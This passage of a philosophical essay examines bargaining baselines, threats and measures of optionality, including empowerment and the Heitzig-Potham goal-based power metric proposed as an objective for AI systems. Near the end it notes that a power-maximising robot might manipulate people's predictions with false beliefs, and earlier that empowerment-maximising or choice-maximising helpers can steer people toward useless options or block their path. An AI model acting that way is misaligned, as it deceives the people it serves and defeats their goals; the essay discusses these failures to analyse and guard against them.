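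Gauthier adapted a condition from John Locke, who said that people may take things from nature if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Robert Nozick read this as a ban on making others worse off. Gauthier thought Nozick's version was too strict, because sometimes you can avoid harming someone else only by harming yourself. His version, which he called the proviso, forbids improving your situation through interaction that worsens someone else's.

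A violates the proviso in dealing with B only if B would have been better off had A been absent, and A is better off than it would have been had B been absent. In Gauthier's example, two people fish along a river, and the one upstream dumps waste that kills many of the other's fish. This harms the person downstream but does not violate the proviso, because the polluter would have dumped the waste even if nobody lived downstream and gains nothing from the other's presence.

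Gauthier argued that rational people would insist on removing any gains that violate the proviso before bargaining starts. He was arguing mainly against the economist James Buchanan. *Liberties, Not Rights* (Torek, 1994) describes Buchanan's model, in which two people each receive a fixed amount of a scarce good. Each can put effort into taking the other's share or defending their own. Eventually they settle into a stable pattern, which Buchanan called the natural distribution and used as the starting point for bargaining.

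Suppose two people each receive 100 units, then fight until one has 110 and the other has 50, having spent the other 40 on attack and defence. If they agree to stop and divide the 40 units saved equally, they end with 130 and 70. The person with 70 is paying a tribute of 30 units to someone who has stopped attacking. Gauthier thought it irrational to keep paying, because going back to fighting would hurt both of them and because paying would encourage others to attack first and bargain afterwards. He thought each should keep the 100 units they first received. In a passage quoted by the blog post *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009), he wrote that someone who seizes the products of his labour and then proposes a deal may compel him to accept, but he "will not voluntarily comply".

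This argument works only if the victim can stop paying. The person with 70 can do that if the attacker would really lose by attacking again. But the weaker party in the running example may have nothing to withhold once the deal is done, and then Gauthier's argument gives the stronger party no reason to worry.

In the example, the proviso's effect depends on how the stronger party got the 30 units. If the weaker party had gathered them and the stronger party seized them, the seizure violates the proviso and bargaining must start from 870 and 50. If the units were lying unclaimed, the stronger party would have had them even if the weaker party did not exist. It has not gained through interaction, so bargaining starts from 900 and 20. Gauthier accepted the same result for a farmer who cultivates land that someone else would have used.

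He added a separate test for exclusive ownership. Several families share an island, and one of them, led by Eve, wants a plot to itself. Eve may have it only if the others end up at least as well off as when everyone shared, which is possible if she farms so intensively that she needs little land. By this test, if the 30 units of supplies were there for both parties to use, the stronger party can't keep them all while the weaker party goes short.

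Torek thinks this last step fails because, to show that Eve may exclude others, Gauthier has to assume what he was trying to prove, that they have a duty to keep out. Torek reads the proviso as leaving people free to use things but giving them few rights to stop others from using them. He argues that someone who has to farm worse land because of you may take enough of your crop to make up the difference, without paying, since this only restores them to where they would be in your absence. The weaker party could likewise take the 30 units. That freedom is of little use to someone who is ill and would have to get past the owner of the other 870.

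### Objections to the proviso

The proviso does not help people who were badly off to begin with. Lehning (1990), in *Right Constraints?*, stresses that Gauthier distinguishes worsening someone's situation from failing to better it, and forbids only the first. Suppose nobody took anything and the weaker party arrived with 20 units and a disease. The proviso then leaves the baseline at 20 and does not by itself rule out an x of 1.

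A defender could reply that the proviso only settles what people bring to the bargain, and that a duty to help the poor can be added separately. I don't think this is a small addition, because the duty would set the baseline wherever it required more than the proviso does. In the sweatshop dispute, owners who buy up rival employers have made the workers' position worse, but a factory that opens in a region that was always poor has not.

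Another of Hubin and Lambeth's objections concerns cases where somebody has to lose. Gauthier lets you make others worse off if that is the only way to avoid becoming worse off yourself, and they say he sets no limit on how much worse. Torek notes that Gauthier does require you to keep the other person's loss as small as possible. But the smallest possible loss can still be large. If the stronger party could save one unit only by destroying all 20 of the weaker party's units, the proviso would allow it.

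Their most damaging case against using the proviso in trade has two slave owners, one cruel and the other worse. If the first were absent, the second would own all the slaves. The first owner's slaves are therefore better off than they would be in his absence, so by Gauthier's test he has not worsened their situation. Any employer with a harsher competitor nearby could use the same excuse. Similarly, if a second collector would have taken the 30 units anyway, then by this test the stronger party has done the weaker one no harm, and the baseline drops back to 20.

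It is also unclear how long we should imagine A to be absent. If A had never existed, A's children wouldn't exist either, so A could treat them very badly before they counted as worse off. If we imagine A absent only briefly, the proviso forbids ordinary competition, because the loser of a contest would have won if the winner had been away that day.

Hubin and Lambeth also think the proviso forbids too much. A bounty hunter who returns a criminal to his victim for punishment earns a fee by making the criminal worse off, which violates the proviso but seems permissible. They suggest reading the proviso as part of a theory of what justice requires when everybody complies, so that it doesn't apply to dealings with wrongdoers. This reading makes the proviso less useful as a general rule of conduct but hardly affects its use as a baseline, since a baseline can describe a history in which nobody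 did wrong.

### How threats move the disagreement point

A party can also shift the baseline without taking anything, by threatening to do damage if the talks fail. In Nash's 1953 extension of his theory, the parties choose their threats before they bargain, and these threats fix the disagreement point. Each party therefore picks the threat that will get it the best final agreement. In equilibrium, neither party can get a better agreement by changing only its own threat.

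With linear utility and freely divisible goods, the weaker party ends up with half of the following sum:

1,000 + weaker party's disagreement holdings − stronger party's disagreement holdings

For 20 and 900 this gives 60, which matches the earlier x of 40. Suppose the stronger party could give up 4 units to spoil 14 of the weaker party's. If it commits to doing so when talks fail, the disagreement point becomes 6 for the weaker party and 896 for the stronger. The weaker party then ends with 55, which no longer covers treatment and fuel, even though the stronger party has spoiled nothing. Committing to any threat that would take more from the other side than from the threatener improves the threatener's result by half the difference.

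In an example from Treutlein, two players both get 3 if each pursues its own interests. If they bargain from that outcome under Nash's rule, both get 4. But one player can threaten an action that would reduce its own payoff to 2 and the other's to −3. If they bargain from the threatened outcome instead, Nash's rule gives the player making the threat 4.75 and the other player 2.5, less than the 3 it would get without bargaining.

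Treutlein has two doubts about using such threats as a baseline. People often can't commit themselves to an action they would regret, and rational agents should arguably refuse to give in to coercion, which would make threatening them pointless.

### The landlord and the merchant

Threats can work through other people. In *One Kind of Power*, the economist Kaushik Basu (1986) modelled a village with a landlord, a labourer and a merchant. The labourer works for the landlord, and both buy goods from the merchant, the landlord in larger amounts.

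Economists had usually assumed that the harshest landlord makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which leaves the labourer no better off than if he had no job but could still trade with the merchant.

Basu's landlord goes further. He also threatens to stop buying from the merchant if the labourer refuses the job and the merchant keeps serving him. The merchant would rather keep the bigger customer, so he would cut the labourer off. Since refusing would leave the labourer with nobody to trade with, he will accept any terms slightly better than that. He ends up worse off than if he had no dealings with the landlord and could still trade with the merchant.

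In the running example, suppose that 12 of the weaker party's 20 units come from trading with a merchant. If the stronger party can get the merchant to stop trading with the weaker party, the weaker party will have only 8 units if it refuses a deal. It would then accept a deal that leaves it with 9, so x would be −11 and the stronger party would have 991.

The landlord threatens only to refuse to trade, which people are normally free to do. He may not even need to state the threat if he is known for punishing anyone who deals with people who have slighted him. Basu still calls the result coercion. He imagines the landlord, the labourer and the merchant living on separate islands, with the merchant visiting the other two. Once the labourer meets the landlord, he can't return to his earlier position, just as a mugger's victim can choose between his watch and his life but can no longer keep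 both. By contrast, a customer who dislikes a shop's prices can walk out no worse off than before.

The labourer's deal is a small gain compared with what happens if talks fail, but a loss compared with never having met the landlord. It also violates Gauthier's proviso, because the landlord profits from the labourer's work while the labourer would be better off without the landlord. The proviso is much more useful here than in the case of someone who was always poor.

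The threat may not be credible. Basu quotes Amartya Sen's point that once bargaining has failed, carrying out a threat brings no direct benefit, and the other side knows this. A landlord who stops buying from the only merchant goes without goods himself. Basu answers that threats happen in reality, so a theory should allow for them. *Triadic power relations in rural Nepal* (Hatlebakk, 2011) gives him some support. It finds that the threat becomes credible with one landlord and several merchants, presumably because the landlord can drop one merchant and buy from another. It also estimates how Nepalese wages vary with the number of landlords and the distance to merchants, and the pattern supports the three-party model. This evidence is indirect because it comes from wages rather than observed threats.

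### Bargaining that ignores threats

*Unifying Bargaining*, a series of posts on the Alignment Forum by the user Diffractor, connects Nash's solution with other ways of dividing gains and looks for improvements. One of these ways, the CoCo value, gives the same division as the threat formula above when two parties can pay each other. The main complaint in Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* is that the CoCo value rewards people for inventing ways to hurt each other. If you acquire an option that you don't care about but that I would pay $1,000 to avoid, you can demand $500 for not using it.

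Diffractor traces the problem to the harmless-sounding axiom that having more actions available should never leave you with less. Nash's 1953 model has a version of this axiom. The counterexample is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. If that driver had a steering wheel, the opponent could ask them to swerve some of the time. This also matters for the optionality proposal, because a simple count of options would include the ability to harm people.

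Diffractor's alternative is to accept a fallback only if each party would want to carry it out after talks failed, given what the other was doing. The parties then divide the surplus over that fallback equally. In the example, the stronger party would not spend 4 units for its own sake to spoil 14 of the other party's, so the fallback stays at 900 and 20, and x stays at 40. But ignoring threats does not undo earlier takings, so it would not raise x to 70.

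Diffractor admits that the proposal has gaps. There may be many acceptable fallbacks and no principled way to choose one. A harmful action is a particular problem when a party is indifferent to taking it, because that party has no reason to hold back. Readers also objected that an agent might do best by actually committing itself to the harmful action, or by changing its own preferences before the talks so that it wants to do the harm. Another suggestion was to use whatever actually happens when bargaining breaks down as the baseline, but nobody observes the outcome of a conflict that the parties avoided.

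With more than two parties, a fallback in which everyone acts selfishly can also be unrealistic. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players get 5, 5 and 15 if each acts alone. If the first two cooperate, they get 8 each and the third gets 5. The first two have no reason to join an agreement that guarantees the third player 15, even though they aren't threatening anybody. Treutlein suggests a fallback that lets the other players make whatever deals are best for themselves, but not do damage just to improve their bargaining position.

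A weaker party can also resist low offers by refusing some of them at random. If it considers 40 units fair and the stronger party offers 10, the stronger party would gain 70 instead of 40. If the weaker party accepts such an offer slightly less than four times in seven, the stronger party's expected gain falls just below 40, so it does better by offering the fair amount. But the weaker party has to be willing to follow through. If treatment and fuel cost only 30 units in all, the offer of 10 would be enough to save it, and it would still have to refuse about three times in seven.

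## How optionality can be measured

To apply any of these rules to optionality instead of utility, we need a way to measure how much optionality a party has. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several measures, usually for other purposes. The measures differ in whether they count options nobody would want, and in how much weight they give a chance of getting something compared with a certainty. Each measure describes a single party, so combining the results for two parties is a further problem.

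### Counting options

The simplest measure is the number of things a party could choose. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that we have to use it if we accept three conditions:

- Any two sets that contain a single option give equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- A set of two options gives more freedom than either option alone.
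- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them gives more freedom.

Suppose one person can have only fuel and another only medicine. They are equally free. If we add food to both sets, fuel and food give as much freedom as medicine and food. By the same reasoning, food and medicine give as much freedom as tools and medicine. So fuel and food give as much freedom as tools and medicine, although the two sets share nothing. Repeating the argument shows that any two sets of the same size give as much freedom as each other. Adding the condition that two options give more freedom than either one alone, every larger set gives more freedom than every smaller one.

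The result is hard to accept, even though the conditions look reasonable. If a person can travel by train or in a blue car and we replace the train with a red car, they lose some freedom, but the number of options stays at two. The problem comes from the last condition, which ignores that a red car adds very little for someone who already has a blue one but a lot for someone who has only the train. Pattanaik and Xu saw this problem and took their theorem more as a reason to doubt the conditions than as a reason to measure freedom by counting options.

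Amartya Sen objected to the first condition because he found it absurd that a choice among three dreadful things should give as much freedom as a choice among three wonderful ones. He thought we can't say how free people are without asking what they have reason to want.

A bare count also makes low offers look generous. Suppose the weaker party in the running example can spend its units on meals or tools at one unit each. It has 231 ways to spend some, all or none of 20 units, and 253 ways with 21 units. An offer of x = 1 therefore adds 22 options, but the weaker party doesn't get treated in any of them.

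### Flexibility and capability

David Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, explained why people want options they may never use. In his model, a person chooses a menu now and an item from it later, without yet knowing what they will feel like. He assumed that a larger menu is never worse, and that if adding some items to a menu is worthless, adding them is still worthless once the menu has grown in other ways. Such a person behaves as though they valued each menu by this sum:

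value of menu = sum over possible future tastes of (the utility of the best item on the menu, given that taste)

For example, suppose the weaker party is equally likely to recover by itself or get worse. If it recovers, fuel is worth 10 to it and medicine is worth nothing. If it gets worse, medicine is worth 10 and fuel 2. Weighting each case by one half, a menu with only fuel is worth 6, a menu with only medicine is worth 5, and a menu with both is worth 10. A second kind of fuel that is never better than the first adds nothing, so near-duplicates no longer inflate the menu's value. Similarly, a menu of fifty miserable jobs is worth no more than a menu with just one of them, if that one is always the least bad.

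The sum depends on which future tastes we allow and how heavily we weight them, and we cannot infer the weights from a person's choices between menus. If we halve the probability of a taste and double its utilities, the person chooses the same menus. A deeper problem is that people can adjust to having little. By this measure, someone who has stopped hoping to leave loses nothing when leaving becomes impossible.

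Sen's capability approach focuses on what people can actually do and be, regardless of what they currently want. He used the term "functionings" for the things people do and are, such as being well fed or taking part in public life. A person's capability is the set of combinations of functionings they can achieve. His best-known illustration compares someone who fasts with someone who starves. Both go without food, but only the person who fasts could have eaten.

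Capabilities also depend on more than what a party holds. A healthy party only has to pay for fuel to leave, while an ill one has to pay for treatment as well, so equal holdings give them unequal capabilities. But Sen declined to fix a list of the functionings that matter or weights for them, and thought that public discussion should settle both. Martha Nussbaum listed ten central capabilities but gave no way to trade one off against another. Without weights, we often can't say which of two people has more capability unless one can do everything the other can. That may be the right answer in ethics, but a party that has to choose a value of x needs a way to compare the capabilities that different values would produce.

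### Empowerment

The most widely used measure in research on artificial agents requires no list. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (2005). They treated the world as a communication channel, like a telephone line, with an agent's actions as the input and the later state of the world as the output. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

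empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of the mutual information between the actions and the later state

Mutual information is the average number of bits an observer would learn about the agent's actions from seeing only the later state. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable states, so eight states give 3 bits. Two actions with the same result count as one. Noise lowers empowerment. If each of two buttons produces its own outcome 90 per cent of the time and the other button's outcome otherwise, empowerment is 0.53 bits instead of 1. If both outcomes are equally likely whichever button the agent presses, empowerment is zero.

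The definition doesn't refer to what anybody wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which this omission causes a serious problem. A person wants one of four outcomes and has three steps to get it. A robot can let the person either operate a board of seven switches that nobody cares about or bring about the outcomes.

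With the board, the person can flip one of seven switches or none at each of three steps, which allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits. With the outcomes, the person can reach one of the four outcomes at any of the three steps, or never reach one, which allows 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the board, and the person can then get nothing they want.

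Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole histories, which includes more than the original definition does. If we count only final states, the board has 64 (6 bits) and the outcomes have five (about 2.3 bits). The ranking is the same, and we can make the gap as large as we like by adding switches.

They also show that no measure of this kind can detect when requests bring the wrong things. Suppose a person wants either treatment or fuel, and whichever they ask for arrives 90 per cent of the time. Someone then swaps the connections, so that asking for treatment brings fuel and asking for fuel brings treatment. What arrives still gives an observer 0.9 bits of information about what the person wanted, the same as before the swap. But if the person keeps asking in the old way, they never get what they asked for.

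### Agents that enlarge other agents' choices

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, tried out a related idea in early experiments with simulated agents. They wanted an agent to learn to help another one without knowing its goals, and they did this by rewarding the helper whenever the other agent had more choice. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, which means by trial and error for a numerical reward. The experiments used three estimates of choice:

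- Discrete choice is the number of states the other agent can reach within a set number of steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy, or unpredictability, of where the other agent will be after those steps, given how it behaves.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the other agent's very next action.

Discrete choice is the easiest to understand, but it is impractical in large worlds and leaves out how likely each state is. The entropy measures are easier to estimate, especially immediate choice, which requires no forecast beyond the next move.

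Entropy can be a misleading measure of freedom, though. If an agent is equally likely to go to any of four places, its entropic choice is 2 bits. If it goes to its favourite place 97 per cent of the time and to each of the others 1 per cent of the time, its entropic choice falls to about 0.24 bits, although the same four places are open to it. A helper rewarded for the agent's entropic choice therefore has some reason to prefer an indecisive agent. Entropic choice also rises with noise in the world, whether or not the agent controls it, whereas empowerment subtracts the noise.

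Franzmeyer and colleagues tested helpers that tried to enlarge another agent's choices without ever learning its goal. The helpers had to open doors in small grid worlds, assist with foraging, and protect the other agent in a game of tag. The researchers compared them with helpers trained explicitly to cooperate and with a method based on empowerment. The helpers that didn't know the goal did about as well as those trained to cooperate, and in some cases better. This is some evidence that enlarging an agent's choices serves its goals even when the helper doesn't know them, at least in games where most goals require moving about freely.

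The helper in the grid worlds also failed by blocking a corridor. An agent at the end of a dead end can reach fewer states than one in the open, so a helper can keep the estimate of the agent's options high by keeping the agent out, even if what the agent wants is at the far end. Similarly, in the running example, a stronger party trying to keep the weaker party's options open might refuse to sell it the fuel if the weaker party could never return after leaving.

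### Counting the goals a party can attain

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham presented a measure based on goals in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and revised it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). They intend an AI system to increase this measure on behalf of the people it deals with. The system estimates how well a person could attain each of a wide range of goals that the person might have, so it does not need to know what the person actually wants.

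A goal is a set of states of the world in which the person would have what they were after. For each goal, the system calculates a number C between 0 and 1, working backwards from the end:

- If the person has already attained the goal, C = 1.
- If everything is over and they have not attained it, C = 0.
- Otherwise, C = γ × the average value of C at the next step, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1.

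C is therefore the probability that the person would reach the goal if they tried, discounted for delay. Suppose γ is 0.9, the weaker party needs a day to get to a clinic, and treatment the next day works with probability 0.8. On arrival, C is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. At the start, it is 0.9 × 0.72, or about 0.65.

The next formula combines the values of C for all of a person's possible goals into one number, called individual power:

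I = log2 of the sum, over all possible goals, of C^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) sets how much reliability matters. A person who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log2 k bits of power, whatever ζ is. Because of the logarithm, the bits from independent choices add. For example, someone who can choose among three destinations and, separately, among four meals has 12 combinations, and log2 12 = log2 3 + log2 4.

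Comparing two people shows what ζ does. The first can choose between two sure outcomes. The second can choose between two coin tosses, one that gives A or B and one that gives C or D, and so can attain each of four goals with probability one half.

| | Goals and the chance of each | I if ζ = 1 | I if ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sure outcomes | 2 goals, each certain | log2(2) = 1 bit | log2(2) = 1 bit |
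| Two coin tosses | 4 goals, each with a chance of 1/2 | log2(4 × 1/2) = 1 bit | log2(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits |

At ζ = 1, four even chances are worth as much as two certainties. When ζ is above 1, the certainties are worth more, because ζ shrinks a probability of one half but leaves a probability of 1 unchanged. For any ζ, the four even chances are worth 2 − ζ bits.

Heitzig and Potham derive the form of I from a list of axioms, one of which requires ζ to be above 1. They suggest setting ζ to 2, mainly for symmetry. If a person can bring about whichever of four possible outcomes they like, their power, I, is 2 bits. If the same outcome happens regardless, I is 0. If all four outcomes are equally likely whatever the person does, I is exactly −2 bits at ζ = 2. This symmetry is a weak reason to choose 2 over 1.5 when someone's treatment depends on the choice.

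The reliability axiom also has the unattractive implication that power rises when we move probability from a goal the person is less likely to attain to one they are more likely to attain. Suppose someone has a 90 per cent chance of getting fuel and a 20 per cent chance of getting treatment. At ζ = 2, the sum is 0.81 + 0.04 = 0.85. If we move ten percentage points from treatment to fuel, it becomes 1 + 0.01 = 1.01, so the measure rises even though the person has lost half their chance of treatment. This is reasonable when all goals matter equally, but it is quite wrong if one of them is survival.

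### How the goal-based measure compares with empowerment

Individual power gives the right result for the switchboard. With the board, the person can't attain any of the four outcomes, so every C is 0. With access to the outcomes, every C is 1 if we ignore discounting, and I is 2 bits. The measure also works for crossed wires, because C falls to zero when requests bring the wrong thing. Heitzig is an author of both the switchboard case and this measure, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

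Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in random environments, which they had not designed to make the measures disagree. In each of 50,000 states, a person chose one of eight actions, and each action led to one of five outcomes with random probabilities. Every outcome was a possible goal. They sorted the states into groups of 50 and ranked each group by empowerment and by a quantity that rises and falls with individual power. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.58, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. These environments had no useless switches or crossed wires, so the rankings would probably agree less in realistic ones.

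Unlike empowerment, C also depends on how people really behave, including their mistakes. Heitzig and Potham show that this limits how many options are worth having. Suppose a person is ten times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one. With two options, they pick the one they want 91 per cent of the time, and at ζ = 2 their power is 0.72 bits. With nine options they do so only 56 per cent of the time, but they can attain more goals, and power peaks at about 1.47 bits. With fifty options they do so 17 per cent of the time, and power falls to 0.52 bits, less than with two. Empowerment would keep rising, because it is calculated as if the agent could operate every control perfectly.

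Mistakes also affect how a helper should treat an instruction whose effects can't be undone. Carrying it out ends the person's chance to change their mind, but if the helper never carries it out, the person can't reach the goal. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 10 per cent chance of error at each step, the robot asks for confirmation once and then obeys.

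Because C is a probability, it has the same meaning for every party, so optionality can be at least partly compared between people. This matters for choosing a bargaining rule. A party can't raise its C by wanting something more intensely. But the comparison depends on how we list each party's goals. If we describe the stronger party's possible purchases in great detail and the weaker party's in two broad categories, the stronger party will seem to have more power only because of our wording.

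Heitzig and Potham recognise this danger. As a remedy, they consider treating every possible state of the world as a goal, at least where no two histories lead to the same state. But in their 2025 version they had warned that single-state goals would behave badly when someone refined the description of the world. The warning seems right, because every position of the useless switches would then count as a goal, and a robot might again prefer the switchboard. As Sen thought, somebody has to decide which differences between outcomes matter. Heitzig and Potham preferred not to rely on a list of fundamental capabilities because it is difficult to compile, but choosing a sensible set of goals requires some of the same judgement.

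### Options come in lumps

Suppose the weaker party in the running example has only two possible goals: to stay where it is, which it can always do, and to get treated and leave, which requires 60 units. Without discounting, its power is log2(1) = 0 bits when x is below 40 and log2(2) = 1 bit when x is 40 or more.

Nash's rule with logarithmic utility gave an x of about 32. At that point the weaker party holds 52 units and has gained 59 per cent of the utility it could gain from the trade, but its options have not changed. They change only when it gains a fortieth unit from the trade, which adds the entire bit. The remaining forty units add no options.

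With more goals, the weaker party's power rises in more steps. Suppose it could instead repair its shelter for 30 units or set up a business for 90. Its power then rises to 1 bit at x = 10, when it can afford the repair, to 1.58 bits at x = 40, when it can also afford the treatment, and to 2 bits at x = 70, when the business comes within its budget. The repair adds a whole bit and the treatment only 0.58, because the logarithm increases most with the first option added. The formula gives every goal the same weight, so we need to change the weights if the party needs the treatment to survive.

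When costs are uncertain, the weaker party's bits rise gradually with its resources instead of in steps. Suppose again that there are only two goals, but that the total cost of treatment and fuel is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 70 units. With 52 units the weaker party has a 10 per cent chance of being able to pay, which at ζ = 2 gives it log2(1 + 0.01), or 0.014 bits. With 60 units it has a 50 per cent chance and 0.32 bits, and it needs 70 units for the full bit. To be sure the weaker party can leave, the stronger party now has to pay an x of 50 instead of 40.

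Credit also matters. If somebody would lend the weaker party 8 units, it could leave with an x of 32, though it would be in debt. The effect of a payment on a party's options therefore depends on who else that party can reach. This makes the measure more realistic than a utility function defined only on holdings, but also much harder to calculate.

### When an extra option does harm

Most of these measures assume that an extra option never hurts the agent who has it. Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gives the classic reason to doubt this, which is that a buyer can gain by giving up the option to pay more. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and the seller would take $16,000. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third person that he will not pay more than $16,000, and will lose $5,000 if he does. Paying more would now cost him more than the house is worth to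 him, so a seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000.

The weaker party could try the same. Suppose it makes a binding pledge to give everything it owns to a third person if it accepts any x below 60. Accepting less would then leave it with nothing, which is worse than keeping its 20 units. The stronger party still does better by paying 60 than by letting the talks fail, since it ends with 920 units instead of 900. The weaker party ends up with 80 units because it made most of the possible deals useless to itself. This works only if the stronger party learns of the pledge before making its own final offer, and if someone can enforce the pledge. A poor and isolated party may have no one who can.

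In *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982), Gerald Dworkin described drawbacks of having more choice that do not depend on bargaining. Choosing well takes time and information. Being able to choose also makes people responsible for things that used to be out of their control. For example, once parents can find out before birth that a child will have a genetic disease, others may blame them for having the child. Having a choice also exposes people to pressure about what to choose. If parents could choose the sex of a child, relatives and neighbours might press them to choose a boy. Dworkin concluded that more choice is often better, but that we have to show this case by case.

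David Velleman took the point about pressure further in *Against the Right to Die* (1992). Before I invite you to dinner, you are absent from my table by default. Once I invite you, you can come or decline, but you can no longer be absent without choosing to be. An offer therefore removes one possibility while adding another. This hardly matters with a dinner, but it matters a great deal if the offer is help with dying. Someone who has that offer can only stay alive by choice, and may feel that they owe their family a reason. Having the option can leave them worse off even if they turn it down and are right to do so.

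George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy (1994) found a case where a better fallback can destroy a valuable relationship. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* deals with bonuses that no court could enforce, because only the employer and the worker can judge the work. The employer pays only if keeping the worker's trust is worth more than the bonus.

Suppose an employer earns 20 a year while trust lasts, after paying a worker a bonus of 50 for extra effort, and would earn 10 a year under an ordinary contract if trust were lost. If a permanent income of 1 a year is worth 10 today, withholding the bonus saves 50 now but costs 10 × 10 = 100 in later income, so the employer pays it. Then a better ordinary contract becomes available that would earn the employer 18 a year. Withholding the bonus now costs only 2 × 10 = 20, so the employer would keep it. The worker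 foresees this and stops making the extra effort, so they fall back on the ordinary contract and the employer earns 18 instead of 20. With these numbers, any fallback worth between 15 and 20 does harm, and one worth more than 20 makes the old arrangement unnecessary.

These cases refute the general assumption that adding an option can never hurt its holder, which Kreps built into his first condition and which simply counting options also implies. But they don't show that a poor party is better off with few options. Schelling's buyer chose for himself which options to give up, and he was able to walk away. His example doesn't justify a stronger party removing a weaker party's options for the weaker party's good. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's result applies only where a deal rests on trust, and most of the low offers in the sweatshop dispute come from workers having too weak a fallback.

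### Measuring after others have responded

If an extra option leads other people to behave worse, we should measure what the party can attain after they have reacted. C already does this, because it is the probability of attaining a goal given how everyone else is likely to act in Heitzig and Potham's model. An option can therefore lower a party's power if it provokes others into closing better ones.

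The reply succeeds against Schelling's example. Suppose one of the buyer's possible goals is to get the house for $16,000. Before the bet, the seller would probably have held out for more, so C was low. After the bet, C is close to 1. The buyer has fewer possible actions but a better chance of getting what he wants. The reply also handles Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's case, provided that we can predict the collapse of trust. It covers part of Dworkin's point about the difficulty of choosing too, because long menus lower C when people make mistakes.

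Velleman's point is harder to accommodate. A patient who refuses an offer of help with dying is still alive, so their C for staying alive may hardly change. But they can no longer be alive without having chosen it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues let goals refer to a whole history and not just a final state, as with the goal of never entering a certain room, so we could add the goal of never having to face that choice. However, we would have to think of this goal ourselves, since we couldn't infer it from the structure of the situation.

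Measuring later also means taking other people's bad behaviour as given. Suppose workers gain the right to complain about dangerous machines, and their employer responds by dismissing anyone who seems likely to use it. The measure correctly shows that the workers have lost power. But it doesn't show whose conduct should change, so if we choose the policy with the highest measured power, we might abolish the right when we should have stopped the dismissals.

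Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a robot might also manipulate people's predictions about one another, giving them false beliefs if that made everyone more likely to reach their goals. They suggest penalising the robot for the gap between what people believe and what its own model predicts.

Measuring a party's options is harder when the measurer's own behaviour affects them. A stronger party could offer an x of 1 and argue that the weaker party can still get treated because the stronger party intends to sell treatment at a low price tomorrow. The 2025 version of the measure partly guards against this. Heitzig and Potham model people as expecting the worst action the robot has not bound itself to avoid, an assumption they chose to encourage commitments and not because it is realistic. If the weaker party has to spend its last units on the journey to the clinic, it will set out only if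 the stronger party has bound itself to the low price, so its chance of treatment is low without that commitment and high with it.

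## Combining two parties' optionality into one criterion

The LessWrong proposal requires combining two parties' optionality into a single number, which can reasonably be done in several ways. Depending on the method, the weaker party's recommended share in the running example ranges from 1.7 units to the whole surplus of 80.

To compare them, suppose for now that a party's optionality is the number of units it holds, so that 20 units count as 20 options.

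| Rule: choose the x with the largest... | Value at x = 0 | Value at x = 40 | Value at x = 80 | x it picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two holdings | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Any |
| Sum of the two holdings in bits | 14.26 | 15.78 | 16.46 | 80 |
| Smaller of the two holdings | 20 | 60 | 100 | 80 |
| Heitzig-Potham aggregate | 4.29 | 5.82 | 6.49 | 80 |
| Product of the two gains in bits | 0 | 0.099 | 0 | About 32 |

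The plain sum can't choose between divisions, because it never changes.

Counting in bits (logarithms to base 2) changes this. Between x = 0 and x = 80, the weaker party goes from 4.32 bits to 6.64, while the stronger party only falls from 9.94 to 9.81. The total rises with each unit the weaker party gets, so the rule gives it the entire surplus. This follows from the assumption that a unit opens up more for someone who has few, without any special concern for the poor. The rule would leave the stronger party something only if its bits counted more than nine times as much as the weaker party's.

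The last rule in the table is Nash's, with bits in place of logarithmic utility. It gives the same answer, about 32, because changing the base of a logarithm only changes the units.

The sum of bits depends heavily on how holdings turn into options. Heitzig and Potham point out that each unit of money might buy a fixed number of bits if its owner can pay other people to make independent choices in the owner's favour. If each unit buys one bit, the two parties have 980 − x and 20 + x bits, so the sum of bits is 1,000 whatever x is, as the sum of holdings was. Maximising either the smaller of the two levels or the Heitzig-Potham aggregate still gives 80, because both criteria give more weight to the party with less.

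### Levels and gains

Most of these rules are levels criteria, which look at what each party has after the trade. The product of gains is a gains criterion, which looks at how much each party has gained over a baseline, in this case 900 and 20. We can separate this choice from the choice of formula by applying each formula both ways, always in bits:

| Formula | x if applied to levels | x if applied to gains |
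|---|---|---|
| Sum | 80 | 80 |
| Product | 80 | About 32 |
| Smaller of the two | 80 | About 1.7 |
| Heitzig-Potham aggregate, mild inequality aversion (ξ = 1) | 80 | 80 |
| Heitzig-Potham aggregate, stronger inequality aversion (ξ = 2) | 80 | About 53 |
| Heitzig-Potham aggregate, much stronger inequality aversion (ξ = 5) | 80 | About 20 |

In this example, the choice of formula doesn't matter when applied to levels, because all the formulas give x = 80. The sum also gives 80 when applied to gains, since subtracting a baseline lowers every total by the same constant. But the smaller-of-the-two formula gives 1.7 when applied to gains.

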